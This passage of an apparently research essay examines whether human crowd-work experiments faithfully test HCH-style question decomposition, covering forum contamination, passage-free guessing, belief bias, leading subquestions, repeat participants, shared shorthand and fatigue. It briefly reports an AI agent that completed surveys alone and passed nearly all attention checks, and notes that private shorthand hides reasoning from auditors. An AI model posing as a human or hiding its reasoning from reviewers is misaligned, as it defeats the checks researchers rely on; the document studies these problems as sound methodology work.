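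A tree could therefore be made up of strangers. If an experimenter picked 20 of these workers at random, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one pair had a reported link. But workers choose their own tasks, and a forum post can bring in many who know each other. Among the connected users of TurkerNation, one of the forums, 3.7% of all possible pairs had a link, so 20 of them picked at random would have about seven links among them on average.

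The 13.4% figure is also probably too low. Workers had to take the trouble to exchange nicknames to be counted, and someone can learn from a forum just by reading it, without knowing anyone there. About 59% of the workers used at least one forum regularly.

Choosing good workers makes the problem worse. Connected workers had higher approval rates and were more likely to hold "Master" status, which Amazon awards for quality. The published percentages imply that about 20% of Masters were connected. Connected workers also tended to find the task sooner, so they would be overrepresented in a small experiment that fills up quickly.

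Neither study measured how often workers told each other what a task contained or how they had answered it, though Yin and colleagues warned that such sharing could bias results. In a tree, the effect would depend on what the workers shared. Advice on how to read an unclear instruction would make strangers more like Hugh's copies. A description of another node would be information contamination. Shared answers would also undermine ensembling, because four workers who copied from one another provide only one independent judgment.

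### Guides, groups and workarounds since then

More recent research on commercial data work, such as labelling images to train AI, describes the same habits on other platforms. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reproduces one worker's guide to a task called "No Hatred", which gives other workers tips for understanding the task and avoiding a ban. If several workers handled an ambiguous instruction the same way because they had all read the same guide, an experimenter might wrongly credit the instruction.

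*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of Venezuelan workers based on 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews, reports that online groups help members understand what clients want. According to *Where does AI come from* (2025), data work there has become common among family members, friends and neighbours. Some workers disguise their location or write scripts to get around a limit on how many tasks Venezuelans may do. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) likewise found that workers drew on both close local ties and looser online ones. Face-to-face conversations are harder for an experimenter to detect than forum posts, which leave an archive.

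Separating workers doesn't reliably stop them from communicating. Gray and colleagues found relatively little collaboration on UHRS, Microsoft's own platform, and thought this might be because outside vendors each managed their own pool of workers. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), one worker describes starting a worldwide UHRS group on Facebook and WhatsApp and now having about 20 groups. Other Egyptian workers said platforms restricted contact between them, so they organised elsewhere.

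These studies cover different platforms and countries, so they can't update the 13.4% figure. They show that experimenters who want strangers to work in isolation have to test whether they do, and workers can now also consult a chatbot without involving another person.

### Working for pay

Hugh's copies want a good answer to Hugh's question, but a crowd worker earns the same for hurried work as for careful work if the requester approves it. Verroios and Bernstein made workers describe an event before rating it because nothing else ensured that they had read the summaries. They also hired freelancers from another site to set the correct ranking, since Mechanical Turk workers might not have watched the whole film.

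The approval system can also discourage workers from reporting bad subtasks. Gray and colleagues report that even an approval rate in the low 90s shuts a worker out of most tasks. A worker who says that a subtask makes no sense on its own therefore risks having the requester reject her reply, and she may do better to send a plausible guess. In HCH, a copy who reports that a question is unanswerable gives Hugh a reason to split the problem differently, but the worker's guess hides the bad split from whoever merges the answers.

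Crowd workers also get little chance to learn to split problems well. In Context Trees, the researchers had already decided how to divide the material and what to do with the summaries. Turkomatic's workers chose their own splits, but they took part only briefly and rarely saw how a split turned out. Like Ought's part-time players, crowd workers are a poor substitute for a Hugh who has studied decomposition.

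## Controlled studies of prior knowledge and clues in wording

A participant working alone on one node can still know more than the experimenter meant to tell her. She may already know part of the answer or pick it up from the question's wording. Psychologists and language researchers have measured both effects in experiments unrelated to HCH, and their results help us interpret a human-run tree's score.

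### Exam questions without the passage

In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues ran two experiments with 197 college students. The students scored well above chance on SAT reading questions even without the passages. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard for ordinary test-takers were also hard without the passage. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the task depended substantially on things other than understanding the passage.

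One of those things was the plausibility of the options. *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, by Sorrells and Britton, reports that later work by the same group found that students preferred the correct answer to the wrong ones on more than 60% of the questions. About a quarter of SAT reading questions also contained information that helped with another question.

The College Board revised the SAT in 1994. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave questions of the new kind to students at eight secondary schools, again without passages, and asked them how they had chosen their answers. The most common strategies, which were also the most likely to succeed, were looking for answers consistent with the other questions and working out the passage's main theme from the whole set of questions and options. Education Week (1994) reported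 that the 350 students beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had read the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The comparison probably understates how much reading the passages helps, because Powers and Wilson had chosen students with good verbal skills.

Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin defended the test in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They tried to predict how hard each question was from 65 variables, 46 describing the passage and 19 the question. According to Katz's group in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the passage variables sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question variables explained little. Freedle and Kostin inferred that students who have the passage do use it, even if they could sometimes answer correctly without it.

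That defence is reasonable for an exam in which everyone has the passage. It is less useful for a decomposition tree, where participants are supposed to see very little of the passage. In Ought's Mosaic sessions, for example, 90 seconds was too short to read a passage, so the person at the top of the tree was somewhere between an ordinary test-taker and one of Katz's students. If she picked the right option, the subquestions may have led her to it, or it may have been the only option that sounded like the answer to an SAT question.

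Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that people who hadn't seen the passage guessed a larger share of questions correctly when they saw more questions about it, because they could pool information across the questions. A returning participant can do the same with subquestions. Even if she remembers no quotations or answers from other nodes, she may be able to work out what the passage is about from the questions alone.

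### How much to subtract

Newer studies give scores that experimenters can use as baselines. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, paid people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific to answer four-option reading questions with and without the passage. Some of the questions came from RACE, a large collection of English exam questions for Chinese school students, and the rest came from OneStopQA, a smaller set that Berzak and colleagues wrote to be hard to guess. They also trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the same task.

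| Who answered | What they saw | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participants | Question and options | 39% | 32% |
| Paid participants | Passage, question and options | 75% | 81% |
| RoBERTa | Options only | 40% | 35% |
| RoBERTa | Question and options | 47% | 37% |
| RoBERTa | Passage, question and options | 83% | 86% |

Suppose a tree answers 60% of RACE questions correctly, where chance is 25%. It gained 35 of the 75 percentage points available above chance, or 47%. But if its participants could have answered 39% correctly without any passage, and would have got the same questions right in the tree, then the tree added only 21 of the remaining 61 points, or 34%, which is more than a quarter lower than the first figure.

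An average baseline hides large differences between questions. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained a model to answer without the passage and used its confidence to find the guessable questions. If the model gives option y a probability P(y), its uncertainty is the entropy H, and the "effective number of options" is N:

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), and N = 2ᴴ.

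One question is about the name of Mina's sister, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Someone who rules out David and has no preference among the others gives each a probability of 1/3, so N is 3. N is 4 when nobody can guess the answer and close to 1 when the answer is obvious.

Three graduate students then tried the questions without the passages. They got 92% of the 100 most guessable questions right and 32% of the 100 least guessable. A tree tested only on the most guessable questions could score over 90% without decomposing anything.

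The model's guesses are an imperfect guide to people's, however. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, 18% of RACE questions were guessed correctly by both the participants and RoBERTa, about the overlap expected if their successes were independent (0.39 × 0.47 ≈ 0.18). Liusie and colleagues found much closer agreement, but they had selected extreme cases. An experimenter should therefore test guessing with people from the same pool as the tree's participants.

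Researchers can write questions whose answers are hard to guess. In an online survey for *PoTeC*, a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading German texts, respondents who hadn't seen the texts scored close to 25% on the comprehension questions, whatever their educational background. Researchers can also use passages that contradict common knowledge. Liusie and colleagues' passage-free model did badly on questions where the usual assumption was wrong. If a tree gets such questions right, its participants can't have relied on what they already believed.

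An HCH given the same exam would earn the same marks without the passage, because Hugh's copies have his general knowledge. The passage-free score therefore casts doubt on the claim that decomposition produced the answers, but not on the claim that the human tree resembles HCH.

### Believing the conclusion

In factored evaluation, participants judge arguments instead of answering exam questions, and their existing opinions can affect the result even when they don't know the answer. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) gave students one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence and asked whether each argument's reason supported its claim. One of the bad arguments was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

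A student could do badly at this in two ways. She might be unable to tell good reasons from irrelevant ones, or she might be able to tell them apart but accept too many or too few. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let h be the share of sound arguments she accepts, f the share of unsound ones she accepts, and Z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

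d′ = Z(h) − Z(f) and C = −[Z(h) + Z(f)]/2.

A higher d′ means that she discriminates better, and a higher C means that she is harder to persuade. Wolfe and Kurby illustrate this with two imaginary students:

| | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient student | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Strict student | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

Both are equally good at telling the arguments apart, and only their standards differ.

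In the first experiment, 40 students with firm opinions on both topics judged 40 arguments about them. Their beliefs made no detectable difference to d′, but C was lower when they agreed with the claim, so they accepted more of the arguments for their own side, both sound and unsound. A second experiment with 118 students had similar results. It included students with neutral views, who were no better at spotting bad arguments than students with strong views. Students who were good at the task were not reliably less biased. In three of four comparisons, those with a high d′ shifted their standards about as much as everyone else.

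Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann found a larger effect with political arguments, as Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Their participants rated arguments that either had good evidence or relied on flaws such as circular reasoning. Whether participants agreed with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as whether it was good, though this ratio would change with better or worse arguments. In another experiment, participants read muddled arguments that used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

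Suppose an argument in a tree has five steps, one judge checks each step, and the argument passes only if all five accept. A sound argument passes 33% of the time (0.8⁵) if every judge is as lenient as the first imaginary student, and 8% of the time (0.6⁵) if every judge is as strict as the second. An argument with one unsound step passes 16% of the time with lenient judges and 2.6% with strict ones. A shift in belief that would be hard to notice at a single node therefore changes the unsound argument's chance of passing by a factor of six.

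This calculation assumes that every judge can tell which side her step supports, but splitting up an argument might prevent that. A judge with strong views on spanking probably has no opinion to protect if she sees only "The study followed the families for ten years" and a quotation from the study's methods section. She will recognise the subject at once, however, if her step is "Children who are spanked become more aggressive". Decomposition could therefore reduce belief bias in the technical parts of an argument but not at the top, where the claims are familiar.

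The instructions also affect whether prior beliefs are relevant. Wolfe and Kurby asked students only whether the reason supported the claim, so the students' opinions of the claim were irrelevant. Ought's film-review judges had to say how likely a claim was to be true, and they could reasonably use what they already believed to answer. An experimenter who wants judges to ignore their prior beliefs should ask a different question.

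Hugh's copies share his opinions and blind spots, so if he believes an argument's conclusion, every copy that judges it will be lenient. On subjects where he has strong views, a crowd with mixed opinions could therefore do better than an HCH.

### Clues that writers leave behind

People who write test items also leave clues without meaning to. Gururangan and colleagues showed this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). Crowd workers had read a sentence describing a photograph and written new sentences that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the photograph. Software given only a new sentence could pick the right label 67% of the time in one large dataset, compared with about a third of the time for guessing. Workers often used words like "nobody" when writing false sentences.

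In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva and colleagues found that models did better when their input identified who had written each item, and that models could recognise the writers who contributed the most items from the text alone.

Berzak and colleagues found the same kind of clue in exam questions. RoBERTa got 40% on RACE from the answer options alone. For OneStopQA, Berzak and colleagues told question writers to make the options similar in length and not let one stand out, and RoBERTa's score fell to 35%. Part of that drop may have come from the model having fewer questions to learn from. But paid participants, who had no such training, also found OneStopQA harder to guess, so the guidelines probably helped.

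Software can learn these patterns from thousands of examples, while a participant in a tree sees far fewer. But she has an advantage the software lacked, because she can ask herself why someone wanted to know the answer to a subquestion.

### A leading subquestion and its rewrite

Suppose the question at the top of a tree is whether an inspector was to blame for the collapse of a bridge. Another node has already found that one of the cables was rusty. The person at the top now writes this subquestion and attaches a page from the inspector's report:

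*Did the inspector fail to mention the rust on the east cable in March?*

The page states that the cables were serviceable, with "some discolouration near the east anchorage". It is debatable whether that counts as mentioning rust. But the participant has learned from the question's wording that there was rust ("the rust") and that the asker suspects a lapse ("fail to"). She can also guess that the parent question is about blame, and she answers that yes, he failed to mention it.

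The asker now seems to have independent support for his suspicion, but some of it is his own opinion repeated back to him. If he sends similar subquestions about three other reports, he may become very confident because of a single hunch.

A neutral version would be:

*What does the March report say about the condition of the cables?*

The neutral question gives away much less, but the participant may now reply that the cables were serviceable. Her summary is fair, but it leaves out the discolouration, the only part the asker needed. She had no reason to think it mattered, just as the workers who read one passage of the detective story had no reason to care about the snow. A full answer would also have to describe every cable and might not fit in a short message.

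A compromise is to ask for every remark in the report about the colour or surface of a cable, in the inspector's own words. The participant will then find the discolouration without knowing what the asker hopes to hear, though she may still guess that corrosion is the issue. But this leaves interpreting the remark to the asker, who already has an opinion about it.

An experimenter can measure the effect of wording by giving the same page to two groups. The experimenter asks one group whether the inspector failed to mention the rust, and the other whether he mentioned it. If 70% of the first group but only 45% of the second say he didn't mention it, the wording has shifted the result by 25 percentage points. If the page is clear, the two figures should be nearly the same.

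HCH permits such clues, and a copy of Hugh could learn more from them than a stranger could. He can ask himself what he would be working on if he had asked the subquestion, and may infer the parent question even when a stranger would notice nothing revealing.

Experimenters who assume a node is cut off from the rest of the tree are therefore assuming something that isn't true of HCH either. Limiting the length of messages doesn't help much, since a hint can be as short as "fail to". If a tree works partly because its questions carry hints, an HCH could work for the same reason. The hints would make it less useful as a check on Hugh's reasoning, because copies who can tell what he expects are less likely to surprise him.

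### Participants with a chatbot

Ought's experiments ended three years before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who repeats them with paid participants has to consider that some will paste the question into a chatbot.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025) estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a text-summarising task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The work dates from 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and fewer people used them. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants on an online research platform reported using language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. The 34% is a share of people, not of answers, and some participants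 may not have admitted using the models.

Even if only 15% of people use a chatbot, most trees will contain a chatbot answer. In a tree of 13 nodes, each given to a different person, the chance of at least one such answer is 88%, compared with 99% when 30% of people use a chatbot.

Catching these participants is difficult. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A dishonest participant could use such an agent, but the result doesn't show how many do. An experimenter could record keystrokes and pasted text, but a participant can read an answer on her phone and type it in.

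A participant who uses a chatbot can draw on more than her context and her own general knowledge. The chatbot may identify a published film review from one quotation, or find the whole text online, which would undo the restriction that the experiment depends on. If she uses the same conversation for several nodes, it also keeps a record of the tree, which can contaminate her answers even if she has forgotten every earlier step.

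Several participants may also consult the same chatbot. Their answers would then agree more often than those of strangers usually do, and might look like the consistent judgments of Hugh's copies. But the agreement would come from the chatbot, and a vote among the participants would repeat its mistakes. An experimenter who wants to learn about people would do better to supervise a small group in a room, even though this makes it harder to give each person only one node.

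## Controlled studies of memory and shared conventions

People in a small, supervised group can't easily consult a chatbot, but the group soon runs out of new members, so the same people have to take part again. They bring knowledge of the material from earlier sessions, along with shared ways of phrasing things that a newcomer would not understand. Psychologists have measured both, mostly in experiments unrelated to decomposition.

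### How often the same people return

Studies that recruit from a large online pool can still draw the same people repeatedly. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, pooled the records of 132 academic studies. The 16,408 completed tasks came from 7,498 workers, about 2.2 each, but the busiest 10% of workers had done 41% of the tasks and the busiest 1% had done 11%. Of 182 researchers who said they used Mechanical Turk, only seven listed repeat participants as a possible concern.

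If a 13-node tree drew workers at random in those proportions, the chance of anyone getting two nodes would be about 3%. Across 20 such trees, however, about 12 pairs of nodes would go to the same person, and nearly all of those pairs would span two different trees. Both figures are slightly low because they treat the workers within each group as equally busy. Workers recruited online are therefore more likely to bring practice and habits from other trees than memories of the same tree.

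Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, found that work was even more concentrated among a few workers in the records of TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. The most active 5.7% of workers had done 42.2% of the tasks. Yet more than half of each year's American workers were new to the site. Researchers often exclude these newcomers by requiring 100 completed tasks, which about 35% of workers didn't have. An experimenter who wants fresh participants can instead admit only people with fewer than 50 completed tasks, as Robinson and colleagues did without any loss of data quality.

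That advice may be out of date. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave workers pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other, but over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated on Mechanical Turk, while most were negatively correlated on two other sites. A new worker has no memory of the tree, but one who doesn't read the question can't stand in for Hugh.

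Other recruitment channels have repeat participants too. In *Survey Professionalism*, Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues (2025) used people's browsing records from 2018 and 2019 rather than self-reports. They found that 15% of participants from the polling company YouGov attempted the same questionnaire more than once, as did 27% of those recruited through Facebook advertisements and 72% of those from Lucid, which gathers respondents from other companies. An experimenter who allows one node per person has to check that people don't come back under another account.

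### What a second visit changes

*Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which people did the same 12 psychological tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. Each task compared two versions of a question or situation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* gives the average difference between versions as 0.82 standard deviations the first time and 0.63 the second, a drop of 23%. If scores were normally distributed, someone given the version that raises scores would outscore someone given the other about 72% of the time the first time and 67% the second.

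The drop was largest for people who got a different version the second time. A participant who returns to a tree similarly sees the same problem from another angle. For example, the wording test with the bridge inspector's report would probably understate the effect of a leading question if some people had already seen the neutral version.

Earlier exposure can also affect people who don't remember it, which is another reason to doubt the judges' own reports of contamination in Ought's film-review experiment.

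Nine standard experiments on perception, memory and language showed no drop in effect size when the same Mechanical Turk workers repeated them three or four days later. Participants could not easily tell what those experiments were testing, so they could make little use of what they remembered from the first visit. Participants in a decomposition tree know they are supposed to find the right answer and can use anything they remember to find it.

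Repeat participants may look more skilful than they are. Chandler and colleagues (2014) gave 100 workers well-known trick problems and unfamiliar problems of the same kind. In one of the well-known problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents, not ten.) Workers who had completed more studies did better on the well-known problems (a correlation of 0.23) but not on the unfamiliar ones (0.04). They had apparently learned about particular problems without becoming more careful thinkers.

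The same could happen to a team that practises on exam questions for two months. If its members improve only on similar questions, they have learned answers and patterns, but if they also improve on new material, they have learned something about decomposition. An experimenter could reasonably include that in Hugh's training.

### How two people build a shorthand

Returning participants also learn how to talk to one another. The standard way to study this is a reference game, in which one person repeatedly describes odd shapes and another identifies them. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) tested eight pairs of students, with a screen between the partners. Each student had the same 12 tangrams, silhouettes made from seven simple pieces. One student, the director, had to get the other to put the figures in a particular order. They could talk as much as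 they liked, and they repeated the task six times with new orders.

One director began by describing a figure as like a person ice skating, with two arms sticking out in front. By the fourth round it was "the ice skater". The other pairs showed the same pattern:

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures settled with one description and one reply | 18% | 84% |

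The whole session took about 25 minutes, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Speakers need evidence that the listener has understood before they shorten their descriptions, so repetition alone isn't enough. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke et al., 2021) cites an experiment in which people repeatedly described the same figures for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions didn't get shorter, and some got longer.

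Hawkins and colleagues model this as a trade-off. A speaker who wants the listener to pick object o tends to choose a message u with a high value of

U(u; o) = (1 − w) log L(o | u) − w c(u),

where L(o | u) is the speaker's estimate of the chance that the listener will pick o, c(u) is the length of the message, and w is the weight the speaker gives to brevity. Let w be 0.05, and compare a one-word label with a ten-word description. If a stranger would understand the label 20% of the time and the description 80% of the time, the label scores −1.58 and the description −0.71, so the speaker uses the description. Once a partner has shown that he understands the label 95% of the time, its score rises to −0.10 and the speaker switches.

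The labels often work only between the two people who made them. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who needed 54 words to identify one figure in the first round, 11 in the third and four in the sixth. When a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions, evidently because they knew the newcomer didn't share their shorthand.

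### From pairs to groups

A participant in a tree usually doesn't know who will work on her subquestion, so she needs conventions that the whole group shares. A label that only one colleague understands is of little use to her.

To see how shared conventions develop, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 Mechanical Turk workers into 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 trials of a reference game with each of the other three in turn, always with the same four tangrams. They analysed the logarithm of message length. If they used natural logarithms, messages became about 17% shorter with each round, then about 54% longer when the partner changed. But the first message to each new partner was about 18% shorter than the first message to the previous partner. People who were not currently playing together also used more of the same words as the game went on.

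They propose that people learn both what each partner understands and what the group understands. After one partner accepts "martini" as a name for a shape, a speaker can't tell whether only that partner uses the label or the whole group does. After several partners accept it, she starts using it with people she has never played with. Members of a team like Ought's, who regularly answered one another's subquestions, had much more time to reach this stage.

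A group can settle on names without its members knowing who the others are. Hawkins and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which large networks of people came to agree on names for unfamiliar faces. On each trial, the software matched each participant with a random neighbour in the network. Participants didn't know who their partner was or how many neighbours they had, so no one could organise the group. A group can reach agreement if its members just repeat whatever worked last time. Turning off the chat in a tree experiment would therefore slow the growth of conventions but not prevent it, because participants can learn them from the subquestions and answers.

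### What a character limit fails to measure

Ought's suggested cap of 400 characters allows 66 words, at about six characters a word including the space. That is enough for one of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's first-round descriptions or eight from the sixth round. The difference would probably be smaller in a typed experiment, because people use more words when they speak than when they write.

Imagine a team that has been judging film reviews together for weeks. One member writes this subquestion:

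*Usual check on closing lines?*

Her colleagues understand these five words as a longer instruction:

*Quote the review's last two sentences. Say whether they praise or criticise the film overall. If they do both, say which comes last, and don't infer a verdict from praise for a single actor.*

The long version has about 190 characters and the short one has 29. The team can fit six such instructions in 200 characters, while strangers can fit only one. An experimenter who counts characters will think the participant needed only 29, but she also relied on about 160 that she already remembered. In the notation πᵢ(c, s), most of the instruction was in her hidden state s rather than the context c.

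If the team has 64 standard instructions, choosing one conveys only six bits of information. The team had settled the rest before the tree began, so the subquestion didn't necessarily leak anything about the review. The experiment shows that people can work from very short messages, but only after learning a long list of instructions.

The subquestion "Same problem as the Stanford quote?" means nothing to someone who hasn't seen that quotation, but a colleague who has seen it at another node will remember what it said about the film. This is information contamination, and a stricter character limit could make it more common because such references save characters.

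Message length is also a poor guide to whether people are developing a shorthand. In *Emergence of compositional abstractions*, one person told another how to build towers out of blocks. An early message described where to place two blocks, while a later one described where to place a whole tower, which it called a "long C". Hawkins and colleagues note that people may use such labels to say more in the same number of words. In a tree with a 400-character cap, messages could stay close to the cap for months while conveying more and more.

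The shorthand also makes the tree harder to inspect. Hawkins and colleagues report that people who weren't there for the first rounds of a reference game often can't understand the final labels. An auditor who reads a finished tree is in the same position.

### Strangers, regulars and copies

Conventions therefore affect a tree differently depending on who is in it:

| What people share | Strangers | Regulars | Copies of Hugh |
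|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private habits of wording and judgment | No | Partly | Yes |
| Labels from earlier trees | No | Yes | Only if Hugh learned them beforehand |
| Labels from elsewhere in the current tree | No | Often | Only if a message explains them |

Strangers can misunderstand each other's descriptions. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) gives first-round results from 83 online games with 12 tangrams. Listeners were wrong 23% of the time when they chose without replying and 20% of the time when they discussed the description first, a difference that could be due to chance. Tangrams are deliberately hard to describe, so ordinary subquestions should cause fewer mistakes. But a tree of strangers could still fail because of misunderstandings that copies of one person would largely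 avoid.

Regulars might do better than copies in this respect. Hawkins and colleagues report that the labels at the end of a reference game are at least as short as the descriptions people write for their own later use. A note to oneself is about as close as an experiment can get to a message from Hugh to his copy, so a well-practised pair may have a more compact shorthand than copies who have never worked on that kind of problem. But this evidence comes from strange shapes that nobody has an established way of describing. Hugh's copies would start with a large shared vocabulary on subjects he has written about for years.

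AI agents are another useful comparison because two agents that run the same model start with the same habits. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that pairs of AI agents succeeded at a tangram game without forming the partner-specific agreements that people form. If both agents already tend to describe a shape the same way, they have less to negotiate. Copies of Hugh might also succeed without such agreements.

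Regulars keep their advantage in a new tree. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, had the partners in 151 pairs describe 20 tangrams separately, play a reference game together with ten other tangrams, and then describe the original 20 again. The partners' descriptions of shapes they had never discussed became slightly more alike. The more a new shape resembled one from the game, the more its description resembled that shape's description. The partners' descriptions also became more alike for shapes that resembled figures they had discussed only once, and there was weaker evidence that repeated discussion increased the effect. In a tree, two regulars might therefore agree about how to read an ambiguous review even if they have never discussed one like it.

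### Which conventions a manual can state

The experimenter can make many conventions legitimate by writing them down. A manual can define abbreviations, give a percentage for "probably", set a format for answers, and describe procedures such as the check on closing lines. It can also explain labels like the square brackets that Relay's players invented. As with Ought's strategies document, Hugh could read the manual in advance, as long as it contains nothing about the current task. An auditor can also use it to look up anything she doesn't understand.

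If someone invents a label halfway through a tree, adding it to that tree's manual would carry information between branches. The person who uses the label should instead explain it in her message, and the explanation should count towards the character limit. A manual also can't include habits that nobody has noticed, such as the shared ways of seeing new shapes that Ji and colleagues found. Ought's strategies document could have recorded the rules the group agreed on, but not habits like these.

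The experimenter could measure how much a manual covers by asking people to restate in full 100 subquestions that regulars wrote. Suppose the writers accept 90% of the restatements by other regulars, 40% of those by newcomers who haven't read the manual, and 80% of those by newcomers who have. The manual would then account for 40 of the 50 percentage points that separate regulars from newcomers. The other ten would come from conventions that are still unwritten, or from things the regulars remember.

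### Progress without understanding

A group can also improve by passing on results that nobody can explain. Relay's organisers pointed to *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, by Maxime Derex and colleagues, in which people took turns trying to make a wheel roll faster and could pass only limited information to the next person. The wheels improved along the chain, though the participants didn't come to understand why.

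A chain of people can improve the wheel by trial and error, without any of them having a theory of how it works. Each person starts with the best setting so far, makes one random change, and keeps it if the wheel goes faster. If each change has a 30% chance of helping, a chain of five people has an 83% chance of finding at least one improvement. This supports the claim that short-lived workers can build on each other's progress. It gives less support to the claim that HCH's reasoning is visible, because an auditor could read every message and still not learn why the final setting works.

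Asking people to explain their thinking can make results worse. When participants in the wheel experiment also passed on a theory, the next person could do worse. Derex and colleagues speculated that the theory had made that person stop experimenting too soon. Similarly, in Relay's 41-player chain, a note that placed the fault in the wrong part of the program would have drawn later players away from the faulty line.

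Copies of Hugh could be misled like this even without a note, because they would all begin with his theories. A chain of strangers may try a wider range of ideas than HCH would, since strangers begin with different theories. To estimate how much inherited theories matter, an experimenter could give half of the chains only the earlier results and the other half the results with an explanation, then count the different approaches each half tries.

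## Studies of fatigue, time pressure and uneven skill

Memory and shared habits usually help a tree, but tiredness, haste and uneven skill mostly hurt it. Research on attention, data labelling and crowd work gives some idea of how much.

### How quickly attention fades

The vigilance decrement is the loss of attention during a long, monotonous task. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on it to Norman Mackworth, who showed in 1948 that people watching or listening for brief signals missed more of them after half an hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to concentrate made no difference.

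The decline can start much sooner. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) flashed characters on a screen about once a second and asked students to press a key only when they saw a zero, which was one character in six. Among 293 students who got no feedback, the ability to tell zeros from other characters fell by 0.60 standard deviations in nine minutes. If individual changes were normally distributed, about 73% of the students did worse at the end than at the start. The published estimates imply that the share of zeros they caught fell by roughly 13 percentage points. In an 18-minute version with 50 students, the ability to tell zeros from other characters fell by 1.09 standard deviations, and the share of zeros caught fell by about 23 points.

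Performance declined much less among students who saw their accuracy every minute and a half. But feedback had no effect at a more selective university, and further analysis suggested that it mainly helps people who score lower on reasoning tests.

The decline also occurs outside the laboratory. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 589 people who worked for 33 minutes without a pause, about half of them online in a place of their choice. Their detections fell steadily during that time.

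Tired people may notice less or become less willing to respond. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. If a judge in a tree must object to stop a bad step, reluctance to respond will let more bad steps through as she tires. If she must approve each step, it will block good ones. An experimenter can reduce this bias by requiring a click for either answer.

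How accuracy changes over time depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants who had to respond often missed fewer targets as they went on, with misses falling from 29% to about 17%, presumably because they were learning the task. When targets were rare, misses rose from 40% to 76%, but these figures are rough because each block contained only two rare targets. Difficulty also matters. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of a demanding task and stayed at about 65% in an easier one.

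A participant who writes subquestions has something to do at every node, so she should tire slowly. A participant who checks hundreds of steps, nearly all of them valid, is in much the same position as Mackworth's watchers. Hugh's attention would also fade if he spent a whole day on one question, because HCH rules out only the tiredness carried over from other nodes.

### Tiredness in annotation work

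Labelling text is closer to the work at a node than watching for zeros. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students worked through seven batches in ten weeks. The study measured their agreement with Randolph's kappa,

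κ = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k),

where A is the share of pairs of labels that match and k is the number of labels to choose from. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means that matching pairs fell from about 94% to 68%.

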